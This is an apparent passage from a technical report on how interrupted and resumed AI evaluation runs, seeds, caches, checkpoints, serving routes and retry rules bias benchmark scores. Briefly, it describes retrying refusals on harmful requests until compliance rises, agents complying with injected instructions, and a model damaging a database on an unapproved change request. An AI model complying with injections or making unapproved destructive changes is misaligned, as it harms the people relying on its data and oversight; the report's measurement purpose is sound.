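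Measures that depend on differences between attempts do become biased. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding agent DeepSWE-preview, running in the R2E-Gym agent program, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent in all five. If the five attempts were identical, all three figures would be about 34 percent. In a test of hacking ability, identical attempts would hide how much an attacker could gain by trying again.

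*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) repeated each item up to 16 times under one fixed seed. The scores settled, but changing the seed moved them by significantly more than the study's baseline fluctuation. Agreement between repeats with the same seed is therefore not evidence that a score is precise.

Different items can also receive the same random numbers. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, draws one random number for every token in the vocabulary and selects the token with the highest ratio of probability to that number. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) show that if a tester gives a whole batch one seed, every request in it receives the same numbers at each step. In five models they tested, 6 to 9 percent of the outputs then began with the same three words as another output, although the prompts differed. With a separate seed for each request, the share was at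 most 0.3 percent. Each output is still a correct random sample on its own, so a tester cannot find the fault by examining one request at a time.

Liu and Han measured repeated text, so the effect on benchmark scores could be smaller or larger. But even weak dependence matters when a test has many items. If the results of any two items have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error for *n* items grows by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). For 200 items and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1.7, which raises a standard error of 3.5 points to 6.1.

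The remedy is again to give each request its own seed. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) derives a distinct seed from each request's identity, then repeats the experiment with one seed for all requests to check whether sharing a seed changes its conclusions.

### Why a fixed seed does not freeze a served model

Even with correct seeds, a model running on a server may give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

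A language model computes many long sums for each token. Rounding differences in these sums usually have no visible effect, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at temperature 0. On one set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another, it gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent, so it chose a different word and built the rest of its output on that word.

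Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of the sums to parallel threads whose scheduling varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The calculations that generate text normally give identical results when the server processes the same batch of requests. But a server combines requests from many users, and it may split the sums differently for different batch sizes. A user who sends the same prompt twice can't control what else is in the batch.

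To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company replaced the calculations with versions that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size caused the differences, at least on this server. The replacement also slowed generation, from 26 to 42 seconds for a batch of requests in a separate speed test.

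Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, although more than 90 percent of its answers diverged at some point. With the 32-bit format FP32, only 2.2 percent diverged, but FP32 takes twice the memory and time.

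These results matter for restarts because a resumed run may use another machine or a different number of GPUs, and may send fewer requests at once since only the leftover items remain. Restarting the model server alone can change the results. When Bounite and Iklassov ran models on their own hardware, one request at a time, identical runs on one server instance always agreed, but two instances with identical settings disagreed on up to 116 of 397 verdicts. Through commercial APIs, repeating an identical run changed 13.8 percent of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

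Agents add further variation, because an early difference affects every later action. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, agent program and temperature ten times and found a spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym still scored from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview in another agent program from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. A tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may measure a weaker system and still not get repeatable results.

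Rates based on fewer cases vary more across seeds. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for their users, the main success rate of Qwen3.5-9B stayed between 29 and 30 percent across three seeds, while its rate of complying with injected instructions was 57, 46 and 47 percent.

Seeds can reproduce the items, their order and the prompts, but usually not a served model's answers. This is one reason to keep finished answers on restart instead of generating them again.

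### A preregistered study that restarted with the same seeds

*Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to exact repetition by running everything on one laptop GPU. The study tested whether models that predict a system's next state respond to the actions they receive. One experiment used DIAMOND, a published model that predicts frames of Atari games. The researchers registered their plan publicly in November 2026, before running the experiment.

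The researchers could not choose the seeds, because they derived them from a random value due to be published about two minutes after they registered the plan. The value came from a public service, specified in the plan, that publishes a new one every 30 seconds. They hashed this value with the hash of the plan to obtain a master value, then hashed the master value with a different label for each seed.

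The run stopped twice, first after one unit (a stretch of simulated play) because of a bug in the access log. Xu and colleagues fixed the bug, restarted with the same seeds, and reproduced that unit exactly.

The second run stopped after 84 completed units because one output differed from its stored value by 2.66 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than the registered limit. The program stores each output as one of 256 brightness levels, spaced about 0.004 apart, and the check compared an output with its own stored level. The difference was a rounding error far smaller than that spacing, not a disagreement between the two runs. A pilot run had already produced a difference of 2.05 × 10⁻⁷, close to the limit, and the researchers acknowledge that they should have noticed this before registration.

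They raised the limit to 10⁻⁵ and started again with the same seeds. They had not yet computed any score for units in which the actions had a real effect, which reduces the risk that they changed the limit to steer the result. They also published a note about each stop before resuming. The final run regenerated all the earlier units, and all 84 they compared were identical.

For an earlier analysis in the same paper, the researchers used saved seeds to repeat part of the work on a machine with different hardware. All test decisions agreed in the 51 groups they compared, but some values computed with a neural network differed slightly. Their first tolerance rule classified four groups as failures only because it divided these differences by reference values close to zero. They corrected the rule before computing any new statistics, and the largest difference under the corrected rule was 8.6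 × 10⁻⁶.

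## Joining old results to new ones after a restart

A resumed run can match every item correctly, repeat every random choice, and still produce a score that no uninterrupted run would have produced, because its old and new results come from different conditions. How much this matters depends on what the harness reuses and what changed during the break.

A harness can reuse four kinds of work:

| What it reuses | What this saves | Main risk |
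|---|---|---|
| Finished results in a log | Whole attempts, with their grades | The remaining items run under different conditions |
| Results from a buffer after a crash | Finished attempts that had not yet reached the log | The buffer no longer exists when the run resumes |
| Cached model responses | Single calls to the model | The rule for what enters the cache favours some outcomes |
| Checkpoints of half-finished tasks | An agent's work so far | The resumed agent faces a different situation |

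### How Inspect resumes a run

Inspect has two commands for resuming. `eval-retry` continues from a single log and works as follows:

1. It reads the log. If the status is "started", which indicates a crash, it first tries to recover more results from the buffer.
2. It rebuilds the task by running the code that the log names, including the task file, the solver and the scorers. It takes the model endpoint, sandbox and other settings from the log, although the operator can override some of them, such as the number of simultaneous connections.
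3. It creates a new log with the same task identifier and carries over the finished items. The old log stays as it was.
4. It runs the items that failed, stopped partway or never started.

The second step can change the test. The log records the task file's name, so if someone has edited the file since the crash, the remaining items run under the edited version while the finished items keep their old grades.

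The buffer is a separate database on disk that holds results Inspect has not yet written to the log. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect keeps the buffer for three days after the evaluation process exits. If the buffer no longer exists, the retry goes ahead with only the results in the log.

Suppose a 100-item run crashes with 60 items finished, 20 of them in the log and 40 only in the buffer. If the operator resumes the next day, Inspect keeps all 60 results and runs the other 40 items. If the operator resumes on the fifth day, Inspect keeps only the 20 logged results and runs 80 items. The delay costs money but does not bias the score, because the 40 buffered items are run again whether they had passed or failed. The operator would bias the score by recovering the 40 results by hand, also running those items again, and keeping whichever set scored higher. With independent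 attempts and a success rate of one half, this would add about 1.8 points to the score on average.

By default, Inspect reruns every item that was in progress at the crash. This can repeat forever if a few items always hang and the operator has to kill the process each time. The option `--incomplete-action error` ends the loop by recording those items as errors. If every planned item then has a final outcome, Inspect marks the log as "success" and stops retrying items that had failed before the crash, although an explicit `eval-retry` can still run them later. A second option, `--incomplete-max`, guards against closing a run this way after a general outage. With a value of 0.1, manual recovery does not proceed if more than 10 percent of the items were in progress.

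The other command, `eval-set`, runs several evaluations together and uses a log directory as its record of finished work. When the operator repeats the command, it runs only the work missing from that directory. It also retries failed evaluations automatically, up to ten times by default. The operator can add models or epochs by repeating the command with new options. UK AISI gives an example that adds a model and two epochs to an earlier set. The later epochs could then run weeks after the first, but the summary averages them all.

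Once an evaluation succeeds, `eval-set` deletes the logs of its failed attempts unless the operator sets `--no-retry-cleanup`. The documentation is inconsistent about crashed runs. The guide to errors says their "started" logs and buffers remain available. But UK AISI's changelog for version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, says cleanup now also removes older "started" logs left by the command's own attempts, along with their buffers. The changelog is probably the better guide to current behaviour. Operators who want to examine failed attempts later should turn cleanup off.

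### Faults in the resume software

Bugs in the code that joins segments can change a score even if the operator makes no mistake. Inspect's changelog records several fixes of this kind from 2026:

| Release | Behaviour before the fix | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.253, 8 August | An `eval-set` retry could count a score of NaN ("not a number") as 0.0 | Items without a valid score become failures |
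| 0.3.263, 3 September | If an operator ended an evaluation early and chose to score its unfinished items or mark them as errors, the log looked complete, so a later `eval-set` command did not run the items still waiting to start | The score covers only part of the dataset |
| 0.3.264, 16 September | `eval-retry` did not reliably reuse the model roles in the original log, such as which model acts as grader | Two different models grade the two segments |
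| 0.3.283, 21 October | A resumed `eval-set` used the sandbox named in the previous log instead of the task's own | The remaining items run in an outdated environment |

The first fault could have a large effect. If a run has 50 passes, 30 failures and 20 items without a valid score, leaving out the 20 gives a score of 62.5 percent, while counting them as zeros gives 50 percent. The effect of the second fault depends on the order of the dataset. If the easy items come first, the items that never run are the hard ones, and the score is too high.

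Since the October fix, Inspect's `eval-set` command has used the task's current sandbox, whereas `eval-retry` takes the sandbox from the log, according to the guide to errors. If someone has changed the task's sandbox since the crash, the choice of command determines where the remaining items run.

### Cached responses

A response cache works at a lower level than the log, because it stores single replies rather than graded attempts.

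The lm-eval harness keeps a separate cache file for each parallel process, so changing the number of processes can keep it from finding stored replies. If the harness deals items out to the processes in turn, item 7 goes to process 3 when there are four processes (numbered from 0) and to process 1 when there are three. After a restart with three processes instead of four, only a quarter of the items would go to the process that holds their stored reply, and the harness would generate the other replies again. This would waste money but wouldn't favour passes or failures, because whether the harness reuses a reply depends on the item's position.

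The storage rules of lmms-eval are less neutral in effect. It stores only deterministic responses, which is sensible because reusing a randomly sampled reply would turn repeated attempts into copies. It also does not store empty replies. After a restart, it therefore calls the model again for items that had empty replies but reuses wrong answers from the cache.

For example, a run might have 200 items on which each attempt has a 50 percent chance of being right, a 40 percent chance of being wrong and a 10 percent chance of being empty. The process generates all 200 replies, then crashes during grading. On restart, the cache supplies the 180 non-empty replies, 100 right and 80 wrong. The model answers the other 20 items again and gets 10 right on average, so the expected score rises from 50 to 55 percent. Further restarts would bring it towards 0.5 / 0.9, or 55.6 percent, the same as leaving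 out all empty replies.

The experiments on served models showed that identical requests often produce different replies, even at temperature 0. The second call may therefore return an answer where the first returned nothing, which may change the score.

The rule exists because providers sometimes return an empty reply due to a fault, and storing it would make a temporary problem permanent. But a model can also return nothing because it has used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning, as in Amar's supply-chain simulation. If the cache stored the reason for each empty reply, a restarted run could repeat only the calls that the provider reported as faulty.

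Similarly, since version 0.3.260, released on 21 August 2026, Inspect no longer caches replies that a provider's content filter stopped. According to the changelog, the `retry_refusals` setting would otherwise get the same refusal from the cache each time. If testers use this setting with harmful requests, Inspect retries only the refusals, so the measured compliance rate is higher than the rate for single requests.

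### What a checkpoint must restore

An agent task can take hours or days, so restarting it from the beginning after a crash may waste most of the work done in a run. Inspect can save checkpoints, but only between the agent's turns. By default, it saves one each time an item has used another 500,000 tokens. After a crash, Inspect creates a fresh sandbox, runs the setup script, restores the latest checkpoint and lets the agent continue.

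For the score to mean the same as in an uninterrupted run, the resumed agent should face the same task with the same resources. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes how far Inspect achieves this:

| Part of the agent's situation | After Inspect resumes the item |
|---|---|
| Conversation and other data that the agent program registers | As at the checkpoint |
| Files in the chosen directories (by default, the home directory) | As at the checkpoint |
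| Files elsewhere, or in any `.cache` directory | Without the agent's changes |
| Running programs, open connections, contents of memory | Gone |
| Tokens, cost, turns and time already used | As at the checkpoint for the item's overall limits, but not for limits set within parts of it |
| Effects outside the sandbox | Not undone |

After a restart, an agent that had started a database server would find its files but not the running server. It would have to notice this and start the server again, which makes the resumed task harder than the original. The agent may also repeat actions that affect systems outside the sandbox. If it submitted a form to an outside service after the checkpoint, the restored conversation doesn't include the submission, and the agent may submit the form again.

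For security reasons, Inspect also does not restore some files, including named pipes, which pass data between programs, and setuid programs, which run with their owner's privileges. If an agent creates either in a saved directory, Inspect cannot resume the item. On a hacking test, creating a setuid program may be a step towards the solution, so the attempts that Inspect cannot resume could include some of the most successful. Dropping them as infrastructure failures would understate the agent's ability.

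The budgets of resumed items also need checking. Before Inspect version 0.3.261, released on 30 August 2026, a resumed item started again with its full allowance of tokens, cost, turns and time. Suppose the limit is 2 million tokens, the last checkpoint is at 1.5 million and the crash comes at 1.9 million. Before the change, the agent kept the work from its first 1.5 million tokens and received another 2 million, so its final answer could draw on 3.5 million tokens. Inspect now restores the count of 1.5 million and leaves the agent 500,000. The 400,000 tokens used between the checkpoint and the crash don't count against the limit, but the agent also loses the work it did with them. Inspect doesn't count the downtime against the time limit either.

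The old fault would tend to raise scores, because long attempts are more likely to be interrupted by a crash and more likely to reach a limit. Upgrading during a run does not fully correct the fault, because checkpoints from older versions still resume with the count at zero.

Other differences can be harder to notice. Until version 0.3.248, released on 17 July 2026, Inspect's standard agent could not condense the restored part of a conversation when the conversation grew too long, so a resumed agent could reach its context limit sooner. The same release moved the backup software's files where agents can't see them. Before that, an agent running with checkpoints could find evidence of them in its sandbox.

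Even when a checkpoint restores the run perfectly, the agent gets a new attempt at everything after it. This is fair if a network fault ended the first attempt. But if the agent ran a command that exhausted the memory, it gets a second chance from a point shortly before its mistake.

### Runs that mix two systems

In a *mixed run*, the segments use different model versions, serving routes, hardware or harness code. A serving route is the provider and set-up through which a request reaches the model. If one system would score *A* and the other *B*, the first handles a share *f* of the items, and both shares are equally hard, the expected score is

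*fA* + (1 − *f*)*B*.

This result describes neither system, and it depends on when the run happened to stop.

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) show in *IB2* how far apart *A* and *B* can be when only the provider differs. Their benchmark, IB², has 128 office tasks in seven groups, including spreadsheets, scanned documents, charts and database queries. In July 2026 they ran the same model weights, Qwen3.6-27B in an 8-bit number format, through two providers. The run through DeepInfra scored 26.12 and the run through CoreWeave scored 62.25. Both runs were complete, and neither contained results from the other.

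The researchers later found a technical limit on each route. DeepInfra accepted at most four images per request, while some tasks required thirteen. CoreWeave advertised replies of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768. A third provider met all the requirements, and a new run there scored 68.27.

If a run moved from DeepInfra to CoreWeave a quarter of the way through, the formula would give an expected score of about 53, compared with about 35 if it moved three quarters of the way through. The only obvious difference between the segments would be the provider's name, which a report that named only the model would omit.

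The image limit cannot account for the whole gap of 36.1 points between the first two scores. The benchmark averages its seven groups equally, and only two of them require images, so failing those two completely would lower the score by at most 28.6 points. The remainder must come from other differences between the routes or from chance, and with only one run per route there is no way to tell how much is chance. The gap is still large enough that the route very likely had a substantial effect.

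Stenstrom and colleagues also ran another model, Qwen3.8-27B, on two routes and obtained scores of 77.38 and 82.54. The harness version and the software that reads the model's tool calls changed along with the route, so the team does not attribute the 5.16-point difference to the route alone.

Hardware can affect results even if the model and provider stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) reports that scores on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources (*p* < 0.01). According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic compared six settings. Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, while larger allowances helped agents solve tasks they could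 not solve before.

Operators often respond to a memory crash by adding memory before they restart the run. If the first 60 percent of the items run on the smallest set-up and the rest on the largest, a uniform 6-point gain from the larger set-up would raise the overall score by 2.4 points. The increase could be greater if the unfinished items need the most memory.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample spare resources, then chose a setting that does not affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, so this kind of calibration should also reduce the number of restarts.

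A harness upgrade can also change an agent's permissions. Since version 0.3.264, Inspect runs several of its sandbox tools as the sandbox's default user instead of always as the administrator. An agent that resumes after the upgrade therefore has fewer permissions than agents had in the first segment, unless the task specifies administrator rights or the default user already has them.

Comparing the segments' scores usually won't reveal such changes, because the segments also contain different items. In the earlier example, the system passes 70 percent of the 120 quick items before the stop and would pass 20 percent of the 80 slow ones afterwards. Suppose a new model version takes over at the restart and is 10 points better on every kind of item. It passes 30 percent of the slow items, so the success rate falls from 70 to 30 percent between segments even though the model has improved. The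 combined score is (84 + 24) / 200, or 54 percent, whereas the old model would have scored 50 percent on all 200 items and the new one 60 percent.

### Reusing finished work or starting again

One policy is to reuse whatever results were finished before the interruption. Inspect's commands largely follow this policy, and for long runs there may be no practical alternative. Suppose a run needs 72 hours and interruptions arrive at random, once a day on average. The run has about a 5 percent chance of finishing without an interruption. If the testers started over after every interruption, the run would take (*e*³ − 1) × 24 hours on average, or about 19 days.

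Always starting over would also introduce bias. If an agent sometimes takes an approach that crashes the whole process, only a run in which it never does so will finish. The published score would then leave out that behaviour.

IB² uses a stricter policy that still allows some reuse. Before a run, its software writes out a complete plan and computes a SHA-256 hash of it. The plan covers:

- the benchmark and scorer versions, and a hash of the file of correct answers
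- the list of tasks and their order
- a hash of every task and of every request as the harness will send it
- the model, route, settings and harness rules

After an interruption, the software recomputes the plan's hash. If it matches the stored value, the run may continue. If anything in the plan has changed, the testers must begin a new run, even if they think the change is trivial. They also may not replace single tasks in a finished run.

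This rule helps because nobody has to judge which changes matter, possibly after seeing some of the results. Such judgments can be difficult. For example, since version 0.3.263, Inspect's response cache has ignored changes to the time limit for a single request, because the limit does not affect what the provider returns. That is reasonable for a stored reply, but if an operator raises the limit before resuming, slow replies that would have failed in the first segment can succeed in the second.

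How hard the rule is to follow depends on the benchmark. The most expensive of the eleven published IB² runs cost $89, so starting again is affordable, but it would be much harder with an agent test that takes days. The rule is hardest to follow when a run needs repair, because the repair, such as a corrected tool or a larger memory allowance, may change the plan.

Even when a new run is required, testers can still select results, because they decide which complete runs to replace. Stenstrom and colleagues list 17 launches, of which they published eleven, replaced four and stopped two early. All four replacements scored higher than the runs they replaced, by 5.16, 6.01, 42.14 and 47.93 points. Replacing a run because of a faulty route should raise the score, but testers who looked for faults only after disappointing scores would produce the same pattern. The researchers give a reason for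 each replacement that does not depend on whether the answers were correct, and they disclose the old scores. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, although the comparison included none of its products.

When a few points separate the systems in a published comparison, the stricter rule is worth the extra work. If testers can't rerun everything, they can still reuse finished work after a change, but they should report the segments separately and describe the change. Under either policy, testers don't need to discard results because of an interruption that didn't change the plan.

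### What a plan hash cannot detect

A plan hash covers what the testers wrote down and what they intend to send, but not what happens on the provider's side. Stenstrom and colleagues list several features of a hosted model that customers cannot observe, including the serving software and its version, the template that turns a conversation into model input, and the hardware generation. A provider could change any of these overnight without changing the hash.

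Even the model can change while its name stays the same. According to Inspect's changelog for version 0.3.269 (25 September 2026), DeepSeek now serves its V4.1 Flash model under two retired names, including `deepseek-v4-flash`. If a run began under that name before the switch and resumed after it, the harness would send identical requests to a different model.

A hash also does not cover any setting that the plan leaves out, such as the Python seed that determined the tool order in Bounite and Iklassov's study. Unless the plan records that seed or fixes the order, two segments with equal hashes can use different prompts.

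Testing the route directly can catch some of these changes. Before a run, IB² sends trial requests to check, among other things, that the route accepts thirteen images, returns more than 32,768 tokens and reports the expected model and provider. Repeating these checks before each new segment would reveal a new image limit or a change of provider. But one route serving GLM-5.2 passed all ten checks and then often wrapped its answers in extra text, which broke the required format.

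Testers can also rerun some finished items and compare the results, keeping the original results for the score. A small sample detects only large changes. With 20 items, independent attempts and a success rate of one half, the difference between the old and new scores has a standard error of about 16 points. That is enough to detect a route that rejects most requests, but not a 5-point change.

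## Deciding which attempts to run again

Even a carefully resumed run contains attempts that ended in an error and have no score. Testers usually rerun these and may also rerun finished attempts whose results look suspicious. Each rerun is another chance to pass, so the rule for allowing reruns affects the score.

### How retries change the success rate

Suppose each attempt at an item succeeds with probability *s*, fails with probability *f* and ends in an error with probability *e*, where the three add up to 1. The harness retries only after an error. The item can then succeed on the first attempt (probability *s*), after one error (*es*), after two errors (*e*²*s*), and so on. With up to *r* retries, the total is

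*s*(1 + *e* + *e*² + … + *e*^*r*) = *s*(1 − *e*^(*r*+1)) / (1 − *e*).

As *r* grows, this approaches *s*/(1 − *e*), the success rate among attempts that end without an error. With *s* = 0.30, *f* = 0.40 and *e* = 0.30, the results are:

| Retries allowed | Pass | Fail | Still in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| One | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Two | 41.7% | 55.6% | 2.7% |
| No limit | 42.9% | 57.1% | 0% |

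If errors count as failures, the score is 30 percent without retries and 42.9 percent with unlimited retries. Which figure is better depends on what causes the errors. If the network drops 30 percent of attempts regardless of how they are going, the system would pass 42.9 percent on a working network, and retries recover that figure. If the system crashes its own sandbox in 30 percent of attempts, its true success rate is 30 percent, and unlimited retries overstate it by 12.9 points. If the network drops 10 percent of attempts and the system crashes another 20 percent, the correct figure is 0.30/0.90, or 33.3 percent.

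Retrying errors that an agent itself causes can also distort comparisons. Suppose two agents each pass 30 percent of their attempts. The first gives a wrong answer in the remaining 70 percent, while the second crashes in 30 percent and gives a wrong answer in 40 percent. If every crash is retried until the agent gives an answer, the second agent scores 42.9 percent and the first still scores 30 percent.

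Errors can bias the result even when the system doesn't cause them. Suppose an agent passes half of its attempts at an item, taking one hour when it passes and four hours when it fails, and network faults occur once every ten hours on average. About 90 percent of the passing attempts finish before a fault, but only 67 percent of the failing ones do. If the harness restarts interrupted attempts from the beginning, the expected score is 57 percent instead of 50. Continuing from a good checkpoint avoids this bias because slow attempts can then finish.

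Retrying still has an advantage over leaving errors out, because it counts every item once. Suppose a test has 50 easy items with a success rate of 80 percent and 50 hard items with a success rate of 20 percent, and random faults interrupt half of the attempts at the hard items. Leaving those attempts out gives (40 + 5)/75, or 60 percent. Retrying them until they finish gives (40 + 10)/100, or 50 percent, which is the correct rate.

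An item can get more retries than the tester intended. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around an agent, warns that when several layers of a program each retry, their retry counts multiply. In Inspect, a tester might allow two retries per item while the `eval-set` command retries the whole evaluation up to ten times, so an item that kept ending in errors could get 3 × 11 = 33 attempts. With an error rate of 30 percent, the attempts after the third would hardly matter. But if an agent crashes in 90 percent of its attempts and passes only 3 percent, two retries raise its score to 8 percent and 32 retries raise it to 29 percent.

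### Rerunning attempts because of their results

The bias is larger when testers choose which attempts to rerun by their scores. If a system passes 30 percent of its attempts and the testers rerun every failure once, counting a pass on either attempt, the expected score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51 percent. This correctly measures how often the system passes at least once in two attempts, but it overstates the single-attempt pass rate. Averaging the two attempts at each failed item lowers the expected score to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 40.5 percent, which is still too high.

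On a safety test, the same habit can understate harm. Suppose a system does something harmful in 10 percent of its attempts. If the testers rerun only those attempts to confirm the behaviour, and count only the harm that recurs, the reported rate falls to 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent.

That calculation assumes that every item has the same 10 percent chance of harm. If the system always did harm on one item in ten and never on the others, the rerun would change nothing. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) found results closer to the first case. Nine models worked on 20 office tasks with access to a database, and Khurdi measured damage by comparing the database before and after each run. No model damaged the database in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32 runs on a task involving a change request that lacked the required approval. Counting only harm that recurred on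 a rerun would be expected to reduce that rate from 15.6 percent to about 2.4 percent. Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so harmful behaviour in ordinary use may recur more reliably.

Testers sometimes need to check whether a harmful result is a grading mistake. They can grade the same record again without giving the system another attempt, but they must regrade passes as well as failures, because grades can vary. In *Accelerate Bench*, a test in which agents speed up scientific programs, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their checking software two more times on 173 finished programs. Ten were judged correct in one check and incorrect in the other. If testers rechecked only the failures, such cases could only raise the score.

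Looking for faults only among failed attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a system passes 50 of 100 attempts, and a brief network delay affects 10 percent of the passes and 10 percent of the failures without changing any result. Testers who inspect only the failures find five affected attempts, rerun them and gain 2.5 passes on average. If they also inspected the passes, they would rerun five of those too and lose 2.5 passes on average.

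### Adding epochs after seeing the score

Operators can also bias a score by deciding when to stop collecting data. Inspect makes this easy, because an operator can add epochs to a finished `eval-set` run. Every attempt then counts equally, even though the operator may have decided to add more because of the earlier results.

Suppose a system passes half of its attempts on a set of 100 items. A tester runs one epoch and publishes the score if it is 50 percent or higher. Otherwise, the tester runs a second epoch and publishes the average of the two. Only low first scores get pulled back towards 50 percent, so the expected published score is 51 percent. The bias grows if the tester keeps adding epochs until the running average reaches 50 percent. With enough epochs it almost always will, so the tester will rarely publish a lower score.

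Adding epochs is harmless if the decision doesn't depend on the score. For example, the plan may set the number in advance, or a tester may use leftover budget to add an epoch for every system in a comparison. A tester can also treat the first epoch as a pilot if the published score excludes its results.

Wanting more precision can be a weaker reason for additional runs, because testers tend to notice uncertainty when they dislike a result. Khurdi planned 32 runs instead of 16 on the main task for two of the larger models before contacting them, reasoning that enlarging the sample only when the uncertainty looked wide would still be a motivated choice.

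### Inspect's warning and the check it recommends

Inspect's guide to its `retry_on_error` setting gives the earlier warning about bugs that only certain inputs trigger, and calls the problem "distribution shift". The UK AI Security Institute recommends that testers check whether retried items in the finished run have significantly different results from the rest. Inspect stores the original errors in the `error_retries` field, so the retried items are easy to find.

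This check can catch a large problem, but it is imprecise when few items were retried. If 20 of 200 items needed a retry and the success rate is about one half, the difference in success rate between retried items and the rest has a standard error of about 12 points, so a difference of 15 points could easily be chance. Retried items may also differ even if the decisions to retry were unbiased, for instance because long tasks are both harder and more exposed to network faults.

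The check can also miss a serious bias. In the example at the start of this section, retries raised the success rate from 30 to 42.9 percent. If the system passes about 43 percent of the items that never needed a retry, the two groups look the same even though retries inflated the rate for the retried items.

Testers can get better evidence about what caused the errors by comparing several systems on the same items. Random network faults should affect all the systems at similar rates, after adjusting for how long their attempts last. If one system has most of the errors, or the errors cluster on one kind of item, the system is more likely to be the cause. Testers can also calculate how much the retries could change the score. If a system passes 90 of 200 items, and 8 of those passes came after a retry, its reported score is 45 percent, but it would be 41 percent if all the original errors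 were the system's own failures.

Two other Inspect settings affect which attempts get repeated. With `score_on_error`, if an item still fails with an error after any item retries run out, Inspect grades whatever the attempt left behind. But if `eval-set` later retries the whole evaluation, it reruns these items despite their scores. A tester can keep errors from triggering such a retry by also turning off the error threshold, so that the log ends with the status "success".

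With `fail_on_refusal`, Inspect records a model's refusal as an error instead of grading the attempt. Testers should check how this interacts with retries before using it on harmful requests. If a model refused 80 percent of the time and the harness retried each refusal up to three times, the measured compliance rate would rise from 20 to 59 percent.

### Comparing published retry rules

Benchmarks differ widely in which attempts they rerun. *HippoCamp* reruns attempts that end in malformed output, an empty answer, a tool failure or a hard timeout, but never reruns a wrong answer. *InfraBench* retries only failures that occur before the agent starts work, while the harness is preparing the machines or the agent program.

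*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faster methods for training agents, retries an attempt only if an infrastructure fault invalidated it. The new attempt uses the same task, model checkpoint and seed, and every retry stays on record. Refusals, mistakes and exhausted budgets still count as failures. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a coding benchmark that includes images, has a similar rule and keeps both the invalid attempt and its replacement. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, scores crashed or timed-out episodes as zero and never reruns them.

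A hypothetical set of 100 attempts shows how much the choice of retries can affect the score. The system passes 50 and gives wrong answers in 30. Another 6 end in malformed or empty answers, 6 time out, 4 run out of sandbox memory because of something the agent did, and 4 end in random network faults after the agent has started work. If only the network faults should be retried, the correct score is 50/96, or 52.1 percent. The table assumes that all items are equally hard and that retries continue until an attempt counts.

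| Rule | Attempts retried | Score | Agent failures that get another attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HippoCamp* | 20 | 62.5% | Broken formats, empty answers, slow work and some crashes |
| Kang and colleagues, causes identified correctly | 4 | 52.1% | None |
| Kang and colleagues, memory failures mistaken for container faults | 8 | 54.3% | Crashes that look like infrastructure faults |
| *InfraBench* | 0 | 50% | None |
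| *PAST-Bench* | 0 | 50% | None |

The *HippoCamp* figure depends on the assumption that the memory and network failures show up as tool failures or empty answers. The rule makes sense for measuring how well an agent finds and interprets files once it delivers a readable answer in time, but the score overstates how often a user would get a correct answer. Reruns also help some systems more than others. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that weaker models are prone to sending empty replies, so rerunning those attempts would make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

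This rule also shows why ignoring correctness when choosing what to rerun isn't enough. Most of the timed-out attempts that Buchanan and colleagues graded had failed, so a tester who reruns every timeout without looking at the grades still reruns mostly failures.

The *InfraBench* rule avoids most arguments about blame, because an agent can't have caused a fault that occurred before it started. The rule suits a test in which agents repair servers and can easily break them. However, an agent loses credit when the network fails during its attempt. If such faults ruin 3 percent of attempts at random, a system with a true score of 80 percent would score about 77.6 percent.

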